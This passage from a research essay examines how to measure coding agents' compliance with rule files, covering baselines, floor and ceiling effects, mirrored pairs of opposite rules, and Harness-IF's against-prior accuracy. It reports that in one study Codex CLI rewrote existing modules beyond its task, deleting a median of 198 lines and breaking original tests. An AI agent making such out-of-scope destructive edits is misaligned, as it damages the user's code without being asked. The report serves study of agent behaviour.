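| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b in qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

In the first three rows, the conditional wording did significantly worse than both the direct order and the order with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent has to judge whether the condition applies to its own action, which makes the rule easier to overlook. Giving a reason made no difference to Opus 5's score, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points and raised gpt-oss-120b's by 14.

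For Sonnet 5, the gap between the best and worst wording is 54 points, far larger than any effect of file structure that McMillan found. His 67.7 percent is therefore the rate for one sentence and shouldn't be read as the rate at which agents obey rule files in general. But Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, so a gap between styles may be due to the particular sentences they chose. The tasks also come from only ten repositories, which makes the p-values too low, as they acknowledge.

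These rates aren't comparable with McMillan's, because Tsuchida and colleagues count a session as compliant only if *every* new or modified function has the comment. An agent with a 90 percent chance of marking each function, independently of the others, would pass 90 percent of sessions with one function but only 35 percent of sessions with ten. By this standard, McMillan's three larger tasks would score about 2 percent, as calculated above, although agents marked between 45 and 73 percent of the functions in them. The 78.0 percent for Opus 5 could mean that it followed the rule better than Sonnet 4.6 did, or that its tasks touched fewer functions.

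Tsuchida and colleagues ran no sessions without the rule and relied on the marker's rarity instead. This is safe for comparing the four wordings because they share the same baseline, which cancels out when one rate is subtracted from another.

The missing baseline matters more for estimating the size of the rule's effect, but the table gives some information about it. Unless a wording makes the marker less likely than having no rule, the baseline can't be much higher than the lowest rate in the row. That puts it near zero for the two models in qwen-code and at about 17 percent or less for Sonnet 5. For Opus 5, the lowest rate is 64.2 percent, which is too high to be a useful limit, so the case for a low baseline rests on McMillan's zeros in another language with older Claude models.

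A baseline anywhere near 64 percent for a meaningless comment is hard to believe. It would require something like a repository whose code already contains the marker, which a text search could rule out. Running one session per task without the rule would also have settled the question with little effort. If none of 86 independent sessions produced the marker, the upper limit on the baseline would be about 4 percent for each pair.

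### The opposite problem: a floor

The two open-weight models in qwen-code complied so rarely that it is hard to rank the wordings. Qwen3-Coder-Next complied in at most 1.3 percent of sessions with any wording, and the test for differences between wordings gave p = 0.343. This doesn't show that wording is irrelevant to the model, because if the best wording yields 1.3 percent, a worse one can lower the rate by only 1.3 points.

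This is a floor effect, where differences can't be measured well because results are already close to the bottom of the scale. Under the sample-size formula used earlier for high baselines, detecting a true difference between rates of 0 and 1.3 percent would take about 600 independent sessions per wording. Tsuchida and colleagues had roughly 240, from 86 tasks.

Whether a floor effect matters depends on the research question. The low rates leave little doubt that the written rule rarely produced full compliance from Qwen3-Coder-Next, because compliance could have risen from zero to 100 percent but barely rose. Finding out which version of a rule works best requires compliance well above zero with the rule and a baseline well below 100 percent. McMillan's rates of 60 to 68 percent are close to ideal for this.

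The cause of the floor is also unclear. A complete failure to load the file is unlikely, since gpt-oss-120b reached 20.4 percent in the same harness when the rule came with a reason. The strict criterion may be partly responsible, because an agent that marks most of its functions still scores zero for the session. Function-level rates would show how much this matters. Tsuchida and colleagues ran both open-weight models only in qwen-code, so they can't separate the effects of the models from those of the harness.

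### Testing with facts newer than the model

Researchers can also get a low baseline by testing knowledge that the model can't have, such as an interface added to a library after the model's training data ends. If the agent uses the interface correctly only when a file describes it, the file must have supplied the information.

In January 2026, Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, published its own account of such a test, *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. The tests focused on interfaces new in Next.js version 16. Without documentation, agents passed 53 percent of the tests. Adding a Skill that contained the documentation did not change the result, but explicitly telling agents to use the Skill raised it to 79 percent. With an index of the documentation placed directly in AGENTS.md, agents passed 100 percent.

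Vercel doesn't name the models or give the number of tests. Its published pass rates all match a whole number of passes out of 19, so there may have been only 19 tests. In that case, the gap between 79 and 100 percent would be four tests.

The baseline of 53 percent is surprisingly high for facts the model supposedly lacks, and far above the marker's zero. Agents may have found the interfaces in the installed package or worked them out from error messages, or some tests may have accepted older techniques.

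Scores can also hit a ceiling when the agent has instructions. Vercel reports that it compressed the index from about 40 KB to 8 KB and kept the pass rate at 100 percent. Since the agent passed every test with both versions, the tests couldn't show whether the longer one was better.

Later agents also learn facts that were new to earlier ones, whereas a meaningless marker stays arbitrary. On Next.js's results page, the 16 current agents pass between 75 and 100 percent of the tests without the AGENTS.md documentation. Five of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon in OpenCode, pass every test, so the documentation can't improve their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, last measured in April 2026, passed 36 percent without the documentation and 64 percent with it.

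That contrast overstates the progress, because tests that an older agent never ran count as failures. The scoring also adds to the ceiling effect, because an agent passes a test if any of four attempts succeeds. An agent with a 50 percent chance on each attempt would pass about 94 percent of the time.

A baseline run can also give the agent access to material it is meant to exclude. According to the release notes for Next.js 16.3, the framework has installed its documentation inside each project since version 16.2. An agent in a "no documentation" run could read it there unless the testers remove it.

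*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deals with ageing by selecting tasks anew for each model. It collects interfaces that library developers added or changed after a certain date, has the model attempt each task three times without documentation, and keeps only the tasks the model fails every time. This guarantees a baseline of zero only in the screening runs, so the tasks still need a fresh baseline, as any selected tasks do.

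Their results also show that tests of this kind measure something other than obedience, because a model that lacks information can fail however closely it attends to the text. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, usage examples alone produced a 67.2 percent pass rate, while a prose description of what the interface does produced 3.2 percent. With the marker, the agent already knows how to write the comment, so the test measures only whether it does.

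Some new facts also conflict with a model's old habits. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes Google's test of whether its models would write code with the company's current software libraries. An answer failed if it used an old one. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28 percent of 117 prompts on its own. With a Skill that described the current libraries, it passed 96.6 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The low baseline came at least partly from a preference for the old libraries, so the Skill had to overcome that preference as well as supply new information.

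In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models descriptions of interface updates, along with the documentation. On average, the models made at least some use of the update in 97 percent of cases when the interface was new and in 87 percent when it was a changed version of an existing one. Ashik and colleagues suggest that the usage a model remembers competes with the text it is given. That would fit Google's result, but a changed interface may differ by a single parameter, which a short program can easily leave out even without such competition.

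## What changes when a rule contradicts a common convention?

In an ordinary Python project, the `# @tracked` rule and the camelCase rule both leave plenty of room for an instruction to raise compliance, but only the camelCase rule requires the agent to give up a habit. Compliance with a rule that contradicts a convention therefore depends on both how strongly the instruction affects the agent and how strong the habit is. The compliance rate alone can't separate these two effects.

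The baseline doesn't help much, because compliance without the rule is near zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the camelCase rule multiplies the odds of camelCase by 100. If the agent would have used camelCase in 1 run in 100 without the rule, compliance rises to 50 percent. If it would have used it in 1 run in 1,000, compliance rises to only 9 percent. A baseline of 50 runs would probably contain no camelCase in either case, so a researcher who saw zero both times could easily blame the rule's wording for the difference in compliance.

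The rule "Write no comments at all" contradicts convention wherever agents comment their code by default, and a single comment anywhere in a file breaks it. An agent might not comment a ten-line script even without the rule, so the baseline for this rule depends on the length of the task. Another rule might reverse the usual order of Python imports, which PEP 8 gives as the standard library, then outside packages, then the project's own modules. That rule applies only to files that import from at least two of these groups.

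Agents sometimes follow the convention even when a rule contradicts it. Huang and colleagues describe two agents that wrote an extra documentation file on a task that invited explanation, although a rule explicitly prohibited it. The clearest case in coding is probably a ban on AI contributions, which agents almost never obeyed when Yang and colleagues tested it.

### Mirrored pairs

In a mirrored pair, the researcher runs the same tasks once with a rule requiring the convention and once with a rule requiring its opposite, and measures how often the agent follows the convention each time.

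effect of the text = P(A when told A) − P(A when told B)

The no-instruction rate doesn't appear in this formula. If the researcher also has runs without the rule, they divide the effect into two parts:

upward part = P(A when told A) − P(A with no rule)

downward part = P(A with no rule) − P(A when told B)

| Rule in the file (invented figures) | Function names in snake_case |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
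| "Use snake_case for function names" | 99% |
| "Use camelCase for function names" | 20% |

Here the upward part is 2 points and the downward part is 77, for a total of 79. A researcher who tested only the snake_case rule would conclude that it has almost no effect, and would need about 770 runs per group to detect even the 2-point difference. Just 7 runs per group give Fisher's exact test 83 percent power to detect the 79-point difference.

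Deleting the snake_case rule would still lose only 2 points, and a team deciding whether to keep the line should use that number. The larger figure, 79 points, shows that the agent's choice of names depends heavily on which rule is in the file, but it doesn't show that the snake_case rule is useful. If an agent ignored the file, the effect would be zero, whatever the agent's default.

The pair also avoids a problem with ordinary baselines, which can differ from the test condition in the file's length, its layout, or whether there is a file at all. The two versions of the file differ by only one word, so all of these stay the same. A baseline without the rule is needed only to split the effect into its parts.

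Agents may also write names that follow neither A nor B, such as `LoadConfig` when told to use camelCase, so researchers should report the two shares separately. If every name is either A or B, the effect equals the sum of the two compliance rates minus 100. In the example, that is 99 + 80 − 100, which is again 79. An agent that ignores the text will therefore average 50 percent compliance over the pair, so an average of 55 percent is close to no effect.

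Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, used opposite rules on a larger scale. They built 40 small Python projects in which the rule file required one convention and the existing code used another, for example `print` in the file and `logging` in the code. For each of 16 kinds of choice, five or six projects set the conventions one way and five or six reversed them. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice, which produced 720 choices. Of these, 90.1 percent matched the file and 4.2 percent matched the code. The rest matched neither.

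A default preference for `logging` can't explain the 90.1 percent, because it would favour the file's rule in some projects and oppose it in others. Subtracting 4.2 from 90.1 gives roughly the mirrored-pair effect averaged over the 16 kinds, 86 points. The effect is 79 points for Claude Code and 93 for Codex CLI. These figures probably understate the influence of the text, since the existing code always favoured the opposite choice. Xu and Wu had no runs without a relevant rule, so their data can't show how much of the effect comes from a rule making a choice more common and how much from the opposite rule making it less common.

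### Swapping opposite rules between locations

Opposite rules can also appear in the same prompt. In a pilot experiment called E0, Huang and colleagues tested which prompt location prevails, using four pairs of contradictory style rules. Each run had one rule of a pair in one location and its opposite in another. The locations were the system prompt, a project file such as CLAUDE.md, the user's request, a tool description and a skill description. Nine model builds completed 916 runs, and scripts scored them all.

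Huang and colleagues swapped the locations of the two rules in half of the runs. If the snake_case rule were always in the system prompt and the camelCase rule always in a tool description, an agent that ignored both and always wrote snake_case would seem to follow the system prompt every time. With the swap, the same agent would seem to follow the system prompt in half of the runs and the tool description in the other half, which correctly indicates that location made no difference.

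With a more responsive agent, the swap removes most of the bias. Suppose the agent follows the system prompt in 95 percent of runs when it contains the snake_case rule and 65 percent when it contains the camelCase rule. The average, 80 percent, fairly summarizes the system prompt's advantage because the agent's habit raised one figure and lowered the other. The effects cancel exactly only if the habit shifts both figures equally, and the swap doesn't help when the habit is very strong. If the agent writes snake_case whatever the prompt contains, the average is 50 percent even if location matters a great deal for other rules.

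E0 had 889 decisive runs and 27 errors. The system prompt, the project file and the user's request tied for the best average rank, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. Huang and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each location a strength. The difference between two strengths is the logarithm of the odds that one location beats the other. The fitted strengths imply that a rule in a project file beats its opposite in a skill description about 87 percent of the time and in a tool description about 76 percent of the time. Against the system prompt it wins about 52 percent of the time, which is too close to even to distinguish at this precision. The user's request comes last in the prompt, so it should have won outright if later text simply overrode earlier text.

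This affects how researchers should run a mirrored pair. If an operator's system prompt already contains a line about snake_case, the agent may follow a camelCase rule in AGENTS.md only about half the time, and the measured effect will be far smaller than without that line.

The ordering appeared in 9,652 of 10,000 resamples of the pooled data, but it is less certain for any particular model, since only six of the nine builds reproduced it individually. All the rules were about style, and the models date from April 2026 or earlier. Huang and colleagues also ran every original assignment before every swapped one, so a change in a provider's service between the two batches would look like an effect of the swap. Because both rules were present in every run, E0 measures which location has priority, not how much a rule changes behaviour compared with no rule. Agents satisfied 79 percent of the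 rules in skill descriptions in the main benchmark, so a location that loses conflicts isn't necessarily hard to follow.

*Control Illusion* (2025) tested whether language models obey the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions. It similarly scores obedience to rank separately from bias towards one instruction regardless of its rank. Some models failed mainly because of that bias.

### Three versions of each rule

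*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) extends the idea from two opposite rules to three incompatible ones. Its 160 tasks involve operating a computer or a simulated robot through a graphical interface, so they aren't coding tasks, but the measurement problem is the same. Each task has one goal and three versions of a rule about how to reach it. One task is to mark a title with the label r8, and the three versions require "[r8] Title", "Title [r8]" and "r8 - Title". An agent that acts purely on habit can satisfy at most one of these, so its average over the three versions can't exceed 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for a pair of opposite rules.

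Three models also attempted a subset of 37 computer tasks and 17 robot tasks when given only the goal. The table shows the share of computer tasks they solved. A task counts as solved only if the agent reaches the goal and follows the rule.

| Model | No rule | Written rule, version 3 | Video, version 1 | Video, version 2 | Video, version 3 | Video, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4% | 67.6% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% |
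| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.7% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 24.3% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.1% | 21.6% | 29.7% | 27.0% | 21.6% | 16.2% |

Without a rule, the models each solved one to three of the 37 computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The written rule raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on computer tasks by 62 percentage points and the other two models' by 22 and 14.

All six successes without a rule were lucky guesses. In one task, the agent has to open one safe cell on each of three Minesweeper boards, and version 3 requires the safe cell closest to the upper-left corner. A model that had seen no rule opened the first safe cell in reading order, which happened to be the required cell on every board. Its habit satisfied the rule even though the rule isn't a common convention. The no-rule figures apply only to version 3, so the baselines for the other versions could be higher.

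Liu and colleagues compared the three versions using video demonstrations instead of written rules. They highlight that GPT-6 Astra solved only 38 percent of tasks under all three versions, half its rate under version 3 alone. But version 3 was its best, and its average across the versions was 58 percent. Its success rate under all three also couldn't have exceeded 48.6 percent, its rate on its worst version, so part of the drop comes from requiring success on every version.

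They suggest that success also depends on what they call counterfactual strength, meaning how far a rule departs from the behaviour expected from the goal alone. If so, compliance should fall steadily as a rule departs further from convention. The evidence consists of two examples. In the puzzle game 2048, models did much better with rules to maximise the score or the merged tiles than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. When labelling the difficulty of problems, models more often followed a rule based on the number of examples on the screen than one based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even.

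Neither example isolates the effect of departing from habit. Keeping the largest tile in a corner is a common strategy among people who play 2048, and it may just be harder to carry out. The rule about IDs requires the agent to look at something the interface doesn't emphasise. No version was the hardest for every model. Version 3 was the easiest for GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks and the hardest for the other two models. A proper test would rate in advance how far each rule departs from the default, preferably using runs without a rule, and then compare rules that are equally hard to carry out.

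ICLWorld offers a useful way to diagnose failures. After the agent watched the demonstration and before it acted, Liu and colleagues copied its context into a separate branch, where they asked a multiple-choice question about the rule. The working agent never saw the answer. On computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 97 percent of these questions correctly but completed only 58 percent of the runs. On robot tasks, it answered 98 percent correctly and completed 20 percent. Much of that gap comes from physical difficulty, such as placing a block in a box. In a coding test, an agent that can state the camelCase rule can also write `loadConfig`, so a similar gap would point to habit or inattention.

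### Earlier tests with labels and bare code

Before coding agents were common, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) built three similar kinds of rule for text classification. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, they told models which word to output for each answer. For film reviews, a natural instruction was to output "positive" for a positive review. A neutral one was to output "foo" for a positive review and "bar" for a negative one. An unnatural one was to output "negative" for a positive review. These correspond closely to aligned, arbitrary and counter-conventional rules.

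The largest models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, did almost as well with neutral labels as with natural ones. With unnatural labels, GPT-4's accuracy was 15.7 points lower than with natural labels, and ChatGPT's was 11.8 points lower. When the instruction swapped a task's original label names, both did about as well as guessing. Their good results with neutral labels therefore poorly predicted their results with labels that contradicted convention.

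The average of about 50 percent combines very different results. On one set of film reviews, GPT-4 lost only 5 points when the names were swapped, and ChatGPT gained 1. On SICK, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 lost 99 points. A loss that large is possible only if nearly every answer was right before the swap and wrong after it. GPT-4 must therefore have produced almost the same labels under opposite instructions, so the mirrored-pair effect was close to zero. Asking the models to think step by step helped considerably on such tasks, but averaged over all nine datasets, GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points below its natural result. These models are more than three years old, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current agents.

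Accuracy in such a test also depends on ability, because the model may give a wrong label by misjudging the review rather than by ignoring the rule. *ChEF* (2023), a framework for evaluating models that read images as well as text, scores each new label against the model's own original answer instead of the correct one. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same three kinds of label. For coding agents, the equivalent is to check whether a rule reverses the choice the agent makes on the same task without the rule.

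*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 instructions that contradict what models learn in training, half in English and half in Chinese. The largest of its eight categories, with 198 items, is code without comments, on which models scored between 62 and 86 percent in English. Other habits were far harder to override. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, scored 72 percent on code without comments but zero on a category that required deliberately wrong answers to simple questions. A model's ability to override defaults is therefore hard to summarise in one number, and a coding study needs several rules that contradict conventions, not just camelCase.

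The comment scores are hard to interpret because the benchmark has no runs without the instruction. One published example asks for a command that exports a database, which a model might well write without comments even if not told to. The same item requires every variable name to be one letter and one number and forbids text outside the code block, so an answer can fail even if it contains no comments.

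### Objections and how to design around them

A rule that contradicts a convention may conflict with the project's tools. If an agent follows the camelCase rule but then changes the names to satisfy the linter, or reverses the imports but a formatter restores the usual order, it will appear to have ignored the rule. Experimenters can prevent this by configuring the tools to accept both the conventional rule and its opposite, and by using that configuration in every condition.

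Existing code is harder to control for. Xu and Wu found that in 20 of the 80 runs where Codex CLI worked from the outdated file alone, it also rewrote old modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. A researcher who measured only task success would have mistaken this compliance for a loss of skill. It is safer to limit the rule to new code, restore and run the original tests afterwards, and count rewrites separately.

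Researchers can also test each rule in both a repository that already uses snake_case and one that uses camelCase. Xu and Wu ran only the two combinations in which the rule and the code disagree. Adding the two in which they agree would show how much the code contributes. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's global rule file giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. Anyone running a mirrored pair should therefore check the global file for similar instructions.

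Another objection is that an agent may take an unconventional rule for a mistake and sensibly ignore it. Xu and Wu's results suggest this is less common than one might expect. Without the added sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its closing message in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86 percent of its choices in those runs still matched the file. In one message, it said the existing modules went "against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. But Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration. This is only a guess, but it may have had better reason to distrust the file on money, because the convention for storing money can affect whether a program is correct.

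The best protection is to choose pairs in which both options work equally well, and to check the closing messages for signs that the agent treated the rule as wrong. If researchers add a reason to make an odd rule look deliberate, the other rule in the pair needs a similar one, because a reason can itself change compliance, as Tsuchida and colleagues found.

Tests that use counter-conventional rules may also understate how well agents follow ordinary ones. If compliance with the camelCase rule is 40 percent, the other 60 percent reflects a habit that most rules in a real file don't conflict with. These tests could also overstate compliance, since a strange rule may stand out more than a familiar one. Running an arbitrary rule on the same tasks helps separate the two influences, as the neutral labels did in the 2023 experiment. If agents write the marker in 90 percent of functions but use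 camelCase names in 40 percent, they are clearly reading the instructions, and habit is the more likely obstacle.

A mirrored pair of rules doesn't need a strong convention. In one version of Zhu and colleagues' repository, two of the three most relevant files used the less common option, and agents chose it in 49 percent of runs. That baseline leaves about 50 points of headroom in each direction, and a rule for either option would look like an ordinary attempt to make the codebase consistent. A pilot would have to check each choice separately, because an average of 49 percent could also come from some choices near zero and others near 100.

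## How much of a benchmark score is default behaviour?

Benchmarks that rank coding agents on rule-following usually lack mirrored pairs of rules and a no-instruction baseline, so their scores don't distinguish following a rule from default behaviour that already matches it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang and colleagues try to separate the two. All 12 models they tested did worse on rules that go against common defaults, and overall accuracy was on average 5.81 points higher than accuracy on those rules alone. The part of the score that agents would have earned without any rules could be several times larger than this gap, and it can't be calculated from the published figures.

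### The main panel

Huang and colleagues built a library of 642 single, checkable rules. They drew rules from the instruction files and contributor guides of public GitHub projects, then filled gaps with rules that a language model proposed and people reviewed. They then built 60 coding items, each with working files, a request that develops over several turns, and a set of rules spread over the places where an agent finds instructions, from the system prompt to the user's messages.

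Twelve models attempted every item three times, which makes 2,160 runs. The items used 302 of the library's rules, and 256 of these received at least one verdict. (Over a quarter of the library is about professional writing, which the coding items don't test.) In total there were 40,104 verdicts, each on one rule in one run:

| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass | 29,176 |
| Fail | 8,440 |
| No opportunity | 2,320 |
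| Partial | 168 |

Only the 37,616 clear passes and failures count towards the scores. Scripts decided about 13 percent of these, for example by matching a pattern or running a command. GPT-5.2 judged the rest by a majority of three votes, sometimes after a scripted first check.

### The zero-injection probe

Huang and colleagues reran the tasks without the target rule in the prompt to find out which rules agents satisfy anyway. They call this a zero-injection probe. They tested nine model builds and labelled a rule if at least five gave the same result. The label is *align-prior* if the rule matches the default behaviour, *against-prior* if it opposes the default, and *neutral* if it does neither.

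The probe's labels are still available for 287 rules. Of these, 106 matched the default, 170 opposed it and 11 were neutral. More than a third of the labelled rules therefore required something that most of the builds did without the instruction, although the rules were modelled on real instruction files.

The other 355 rules have labels from earlier curation or from sources that Huang and colleagues can no longer trace. At most 21 of them (6 percent) can be align-prior, since the whole library has 115 align-prior rules and 12 final labels depart from the probe's result. Among the rules the probe labelled, 37 percent are align-prior. Nearly all of the library's 245 neutral labels also come from outside the probe. The two groups of rules may differ, but it seems at least as likely that people who label rules by judgement underestimate how many of them agents already follow. In that case, some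 of the "neutral" rules would be align-prior rules that nobody has tested.

### Accuracy on the rules that oppose defaults

Huang and colleagues calculate two scores for each model from the same runs:

Acc = passes on all rules / (passes + failures on all rules)

AP-Acc = passes on against-prior rules / (passes + failures on against-prior rules)

AP-Acc stands for against-prior accuracy. The last column of the next table gives an estimate of accuracy on the remaining rules, both aligned and neutral. This estimate isn't in their results, and the method behind it is explained below.

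| Model | Acc | AP-Acc | Gap in points | Other rules (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 | 87% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 | 83% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7% | 71.7% | 5.1 | 82% |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% | 5.4 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% | 6.1 | 83% |
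| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 | 81% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 5.9 | 80% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 | 81% |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 | 78% |

AP-Acc ranges from 66.1 to 78.6 percent. The gap is between 3.6 and 7.4 points for every model. Ranking the models by AP-Acc leaves Claude Opus 4.7 first and swaps three neighbouring pairs: GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 with GLM-5.1, and Seed-2.0-Pro with StepFun-3.5.

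Counting only the against-prior rules hardly changes the order of the models, but it does change the gaps between them. Opus 4.7 leads its nearest rival, Sonnet 4.6, by 2.8 points on all rules but by only 0.1 on against-prior rules. Nearly all of its lead therefore comes from rules that don't oppose the default, where a high score is weaker evidence that the model follows the rules it reads.

The size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a model follows rules. Opus 4.7 and Seed-2.0-Pro have nearly the same gap, yet Opus has the highest AP-Acc and Seed the lowest.

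### The gap depends on the mix of rules

Overall accuracy includes the against-prior rules, so the gap compares a group with an average that contains the same group. If w is the share of counted verdicts that fall on against-prior rules, then

Acc = w × AP-Acc + (1 − w) × accuracy on other rules

and subtracting AP-Acc from both sides gives

Acc − AP-Acc = (1 − w) × (accuracy on other rules − AP-Acc).

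In the main panel, 19,449 of the 37,616 counted verdicts are on against-prior rules, so w is about 0.517. Dividing the 5.81-point gap by 1 − w, or 0.483, gives a difference of about 12 points between the two kinds of rule. On average, the models passed roughly 72 percent of the time on against-prior rules and 84 percent of the time on the others. These figures are approximate because the calculation uses the same pooled w for all 12 models, whose sets of counted verdicts differ slightly.

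The gap would change with a different mix of rules, even if no agent behaved differently. If the difference stayed at 12 points, the gap would be 9.6 points on a panel with 20 percent against-prior rules and 2.4 points on one with 80 percent. A benchmark made up entirely of against-prior rules would have no gap, although default behaviour would probably contribute less to its scores than to those of any other benchmark.

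The same step applies to the verdicts that scripts alone decided, where the mean gap was 13.09 points, more than twice the 5.81 points in the full panel. Only 977 of those 5,013 verdicts are on against-prior rules, so w is about 0.19 and the implied difference between the two kinds of rule is 13.09 / 0.805, or roughly 16 points. With this mix, a 12-point difference would have produced a gap of 9.7 points. Just over half of the increase from 5.81 to 13.09 therefore comes from the mix, and the rest comes from a larger difference between the two kinds of rule. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the families of rules that scripts tend to check, which may well explain the larger difference.

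Rule placement also affects the result. Every counted rule in the user's messages was against-prior, and models passed 54.5 percent of the 1,476 verdicts on these rules. Leaving out those verdicts would reduce the 12-point difference to between 10 and 11 points. It is hard to say whether the rules' position contributed to the low pass rate, but the rules themselves are the more likely cause, because the user's request tied for first place when rules conflicted in the E0 pilot.

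### What the gap leaves out

The 12-point difference is evidence that models do worse on rules that oppose common defaults. It doesn't measure how much of the score is default behaviour, because AP-Acc selects rules by their likely baseline but doesn't subtract a baseline from the score.

The next table has two invented sets of baselines. Both have the same scores as the average model in the panel, with an Acc of about 78 percent and an AP-Acc of 72.

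| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline on against-prior rules | 5% | 20% |
| Baseline on other rules | 80% | 30% |
| Average baseline | 41% | 25% |
| Average instruction effect | 37 points | 53 points |
| Acc − AP-Acc | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |

More than half of the 78 percent would have occurred without any rules in the first case, and about a third in the second. The gap is the same in both cases because both scores used to calculate it come from runs with the rules in the prompt.

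A baseline of 20 percent on against-prior rules is quite possible. The label requires only five of nine builds to agree, so up to four may have satisfied the rule without seeing it. The label is also assigned per rule, not per model, and the model under test may have different habits from the majority. AP-Acc therefore still includes some default compliance, and the amount varies by model.

Difficulty is a more serious complication. An agent that can't easily satisfy a rule will also tend to break it when the prompt doesn't mention it, so a hard rule is likely to receive both the against-prior label and a low score. In one failure that Huang and colleagues describe, two agents greatly exceeded a limit on document size. Agents that write at length by default would break such a limit in the probe. With the limit in the prompt, they might fail because they still wrote at length by habit, or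 because they tried to be brief and misjudged the length. AP-Acc counts both as the same failure. In principle, difficulty could account for the whole 12-point difference, even if agents never followed any of the rules by default.

The results by type of rule have the same ambiguity. Models passed 90.6 percent of verdicts on rules phrased as preferences and 76.0 percent on requirements and prohibitions. Huang and colleagues suggest that preferences often match what agents already do. That would produce this gap, but preferences are also easier to satisfy than strict commands, and a judge may be more lenient about them.

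The panel also has a filtered accuracy score, which excludes a rule from an item when all the agents had the same outcome on it. Filtering lowers Opus 4.7's score from 85.9 to 79.3 percent. It removes snake_case rules that every agent satisfies by habit, but it would also remove a `# @tracked` rule that every agent obeyed, even though that would be strong evidence of rule-following.

### How secure is the difference?

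Huang and colleagues tested in several ways whether the gap might be an artefact, and its direction held up each time.

A rule may apply in one run but not in another, so models can have different denominators. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on only the 2,430 of 3,342 combinations of item, round and rule for which all 12 models had a clear pass or failure. They resampled whole items to estimate a 95 percent interval for each model's gap. The lower ends ranged from 1.06 to 4.83 points, so every interval was above zero. On the same data, the interval for the difference in accuracy between any two neighbouring models included zero, so the three swapped pairs could easily be due to chance.

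They also varied how many of the nine builds had to agree on a label. With the probe's labels alone, the mean gap was 11.8 points when four or five builds had to agree, 10.6 with six and 10.2 with seven. The gap narrowed slightly as the labels got stricter, whereas it should have widened if leftover default compliance had been raising AP-Acc, because stricter labels would then have lowered AP-Acc. This is weak evidence, because a stricter threshold also changes which rules are in each group. The gaps are about twice the full panel's 5.81 points, which suggests that the other labels are less accurate, though the mix of rules may also explain part of the difference.

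Five of the nine builds in the probe share a name with a model in the main panel. Only four don't, so any five builds that agree include at least one of the models being scored. The overlap seems to have made little difference. The mean gap was 6.06 points for the five models that appear in both groups and 5.63 for the other seven. For the three models whose makers had no build in the probe, it was 4.99.

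The labels are less secure than the phrase "observed defaults" suggests, because only 44.1 percent of the counted verdicts on against-prior rules use a label from the probe. Another 46.5 percent use labels from earlier curation, and the origin of the label is unknown for the remaining 9.4 percent.

The judge is a larger weakness, since a language model took part in 86.8 percent of all verdicts. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge 200 of them again. In 84 cases at least one judge gave no usable verdict. On the remaining 116, the two judges agreed 62.1 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.163. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. Two judges guessing at their usual rates would have agreed about 55 percent of the time. Under the second judge, the pass rate fell by 40 points for one model and rose by 33 for two others, but with around ten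 verdicts per model, each shift reflects only three or four verdicts. An earlier comparison with human labels found higher agreement, at 69.0 percent with a kappa of 0.515, but it used a different voting procedure.

Nobody can recalculate the 5.81-point gap under the second judge, because the individual verdicts weren't kept. The scripted verdicts are the best protection against a result that depends on the judge, since they involve no judge and the gap is also positive for all 12 models. It is therefore reasonable to trust the direction of the difference and to treat its size as specific to this judge and this set of rules.

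### Other ways to select rules

Three recent benchmarks outside coding also try to keep default behaviour out of their scores, and all three do it by selection.

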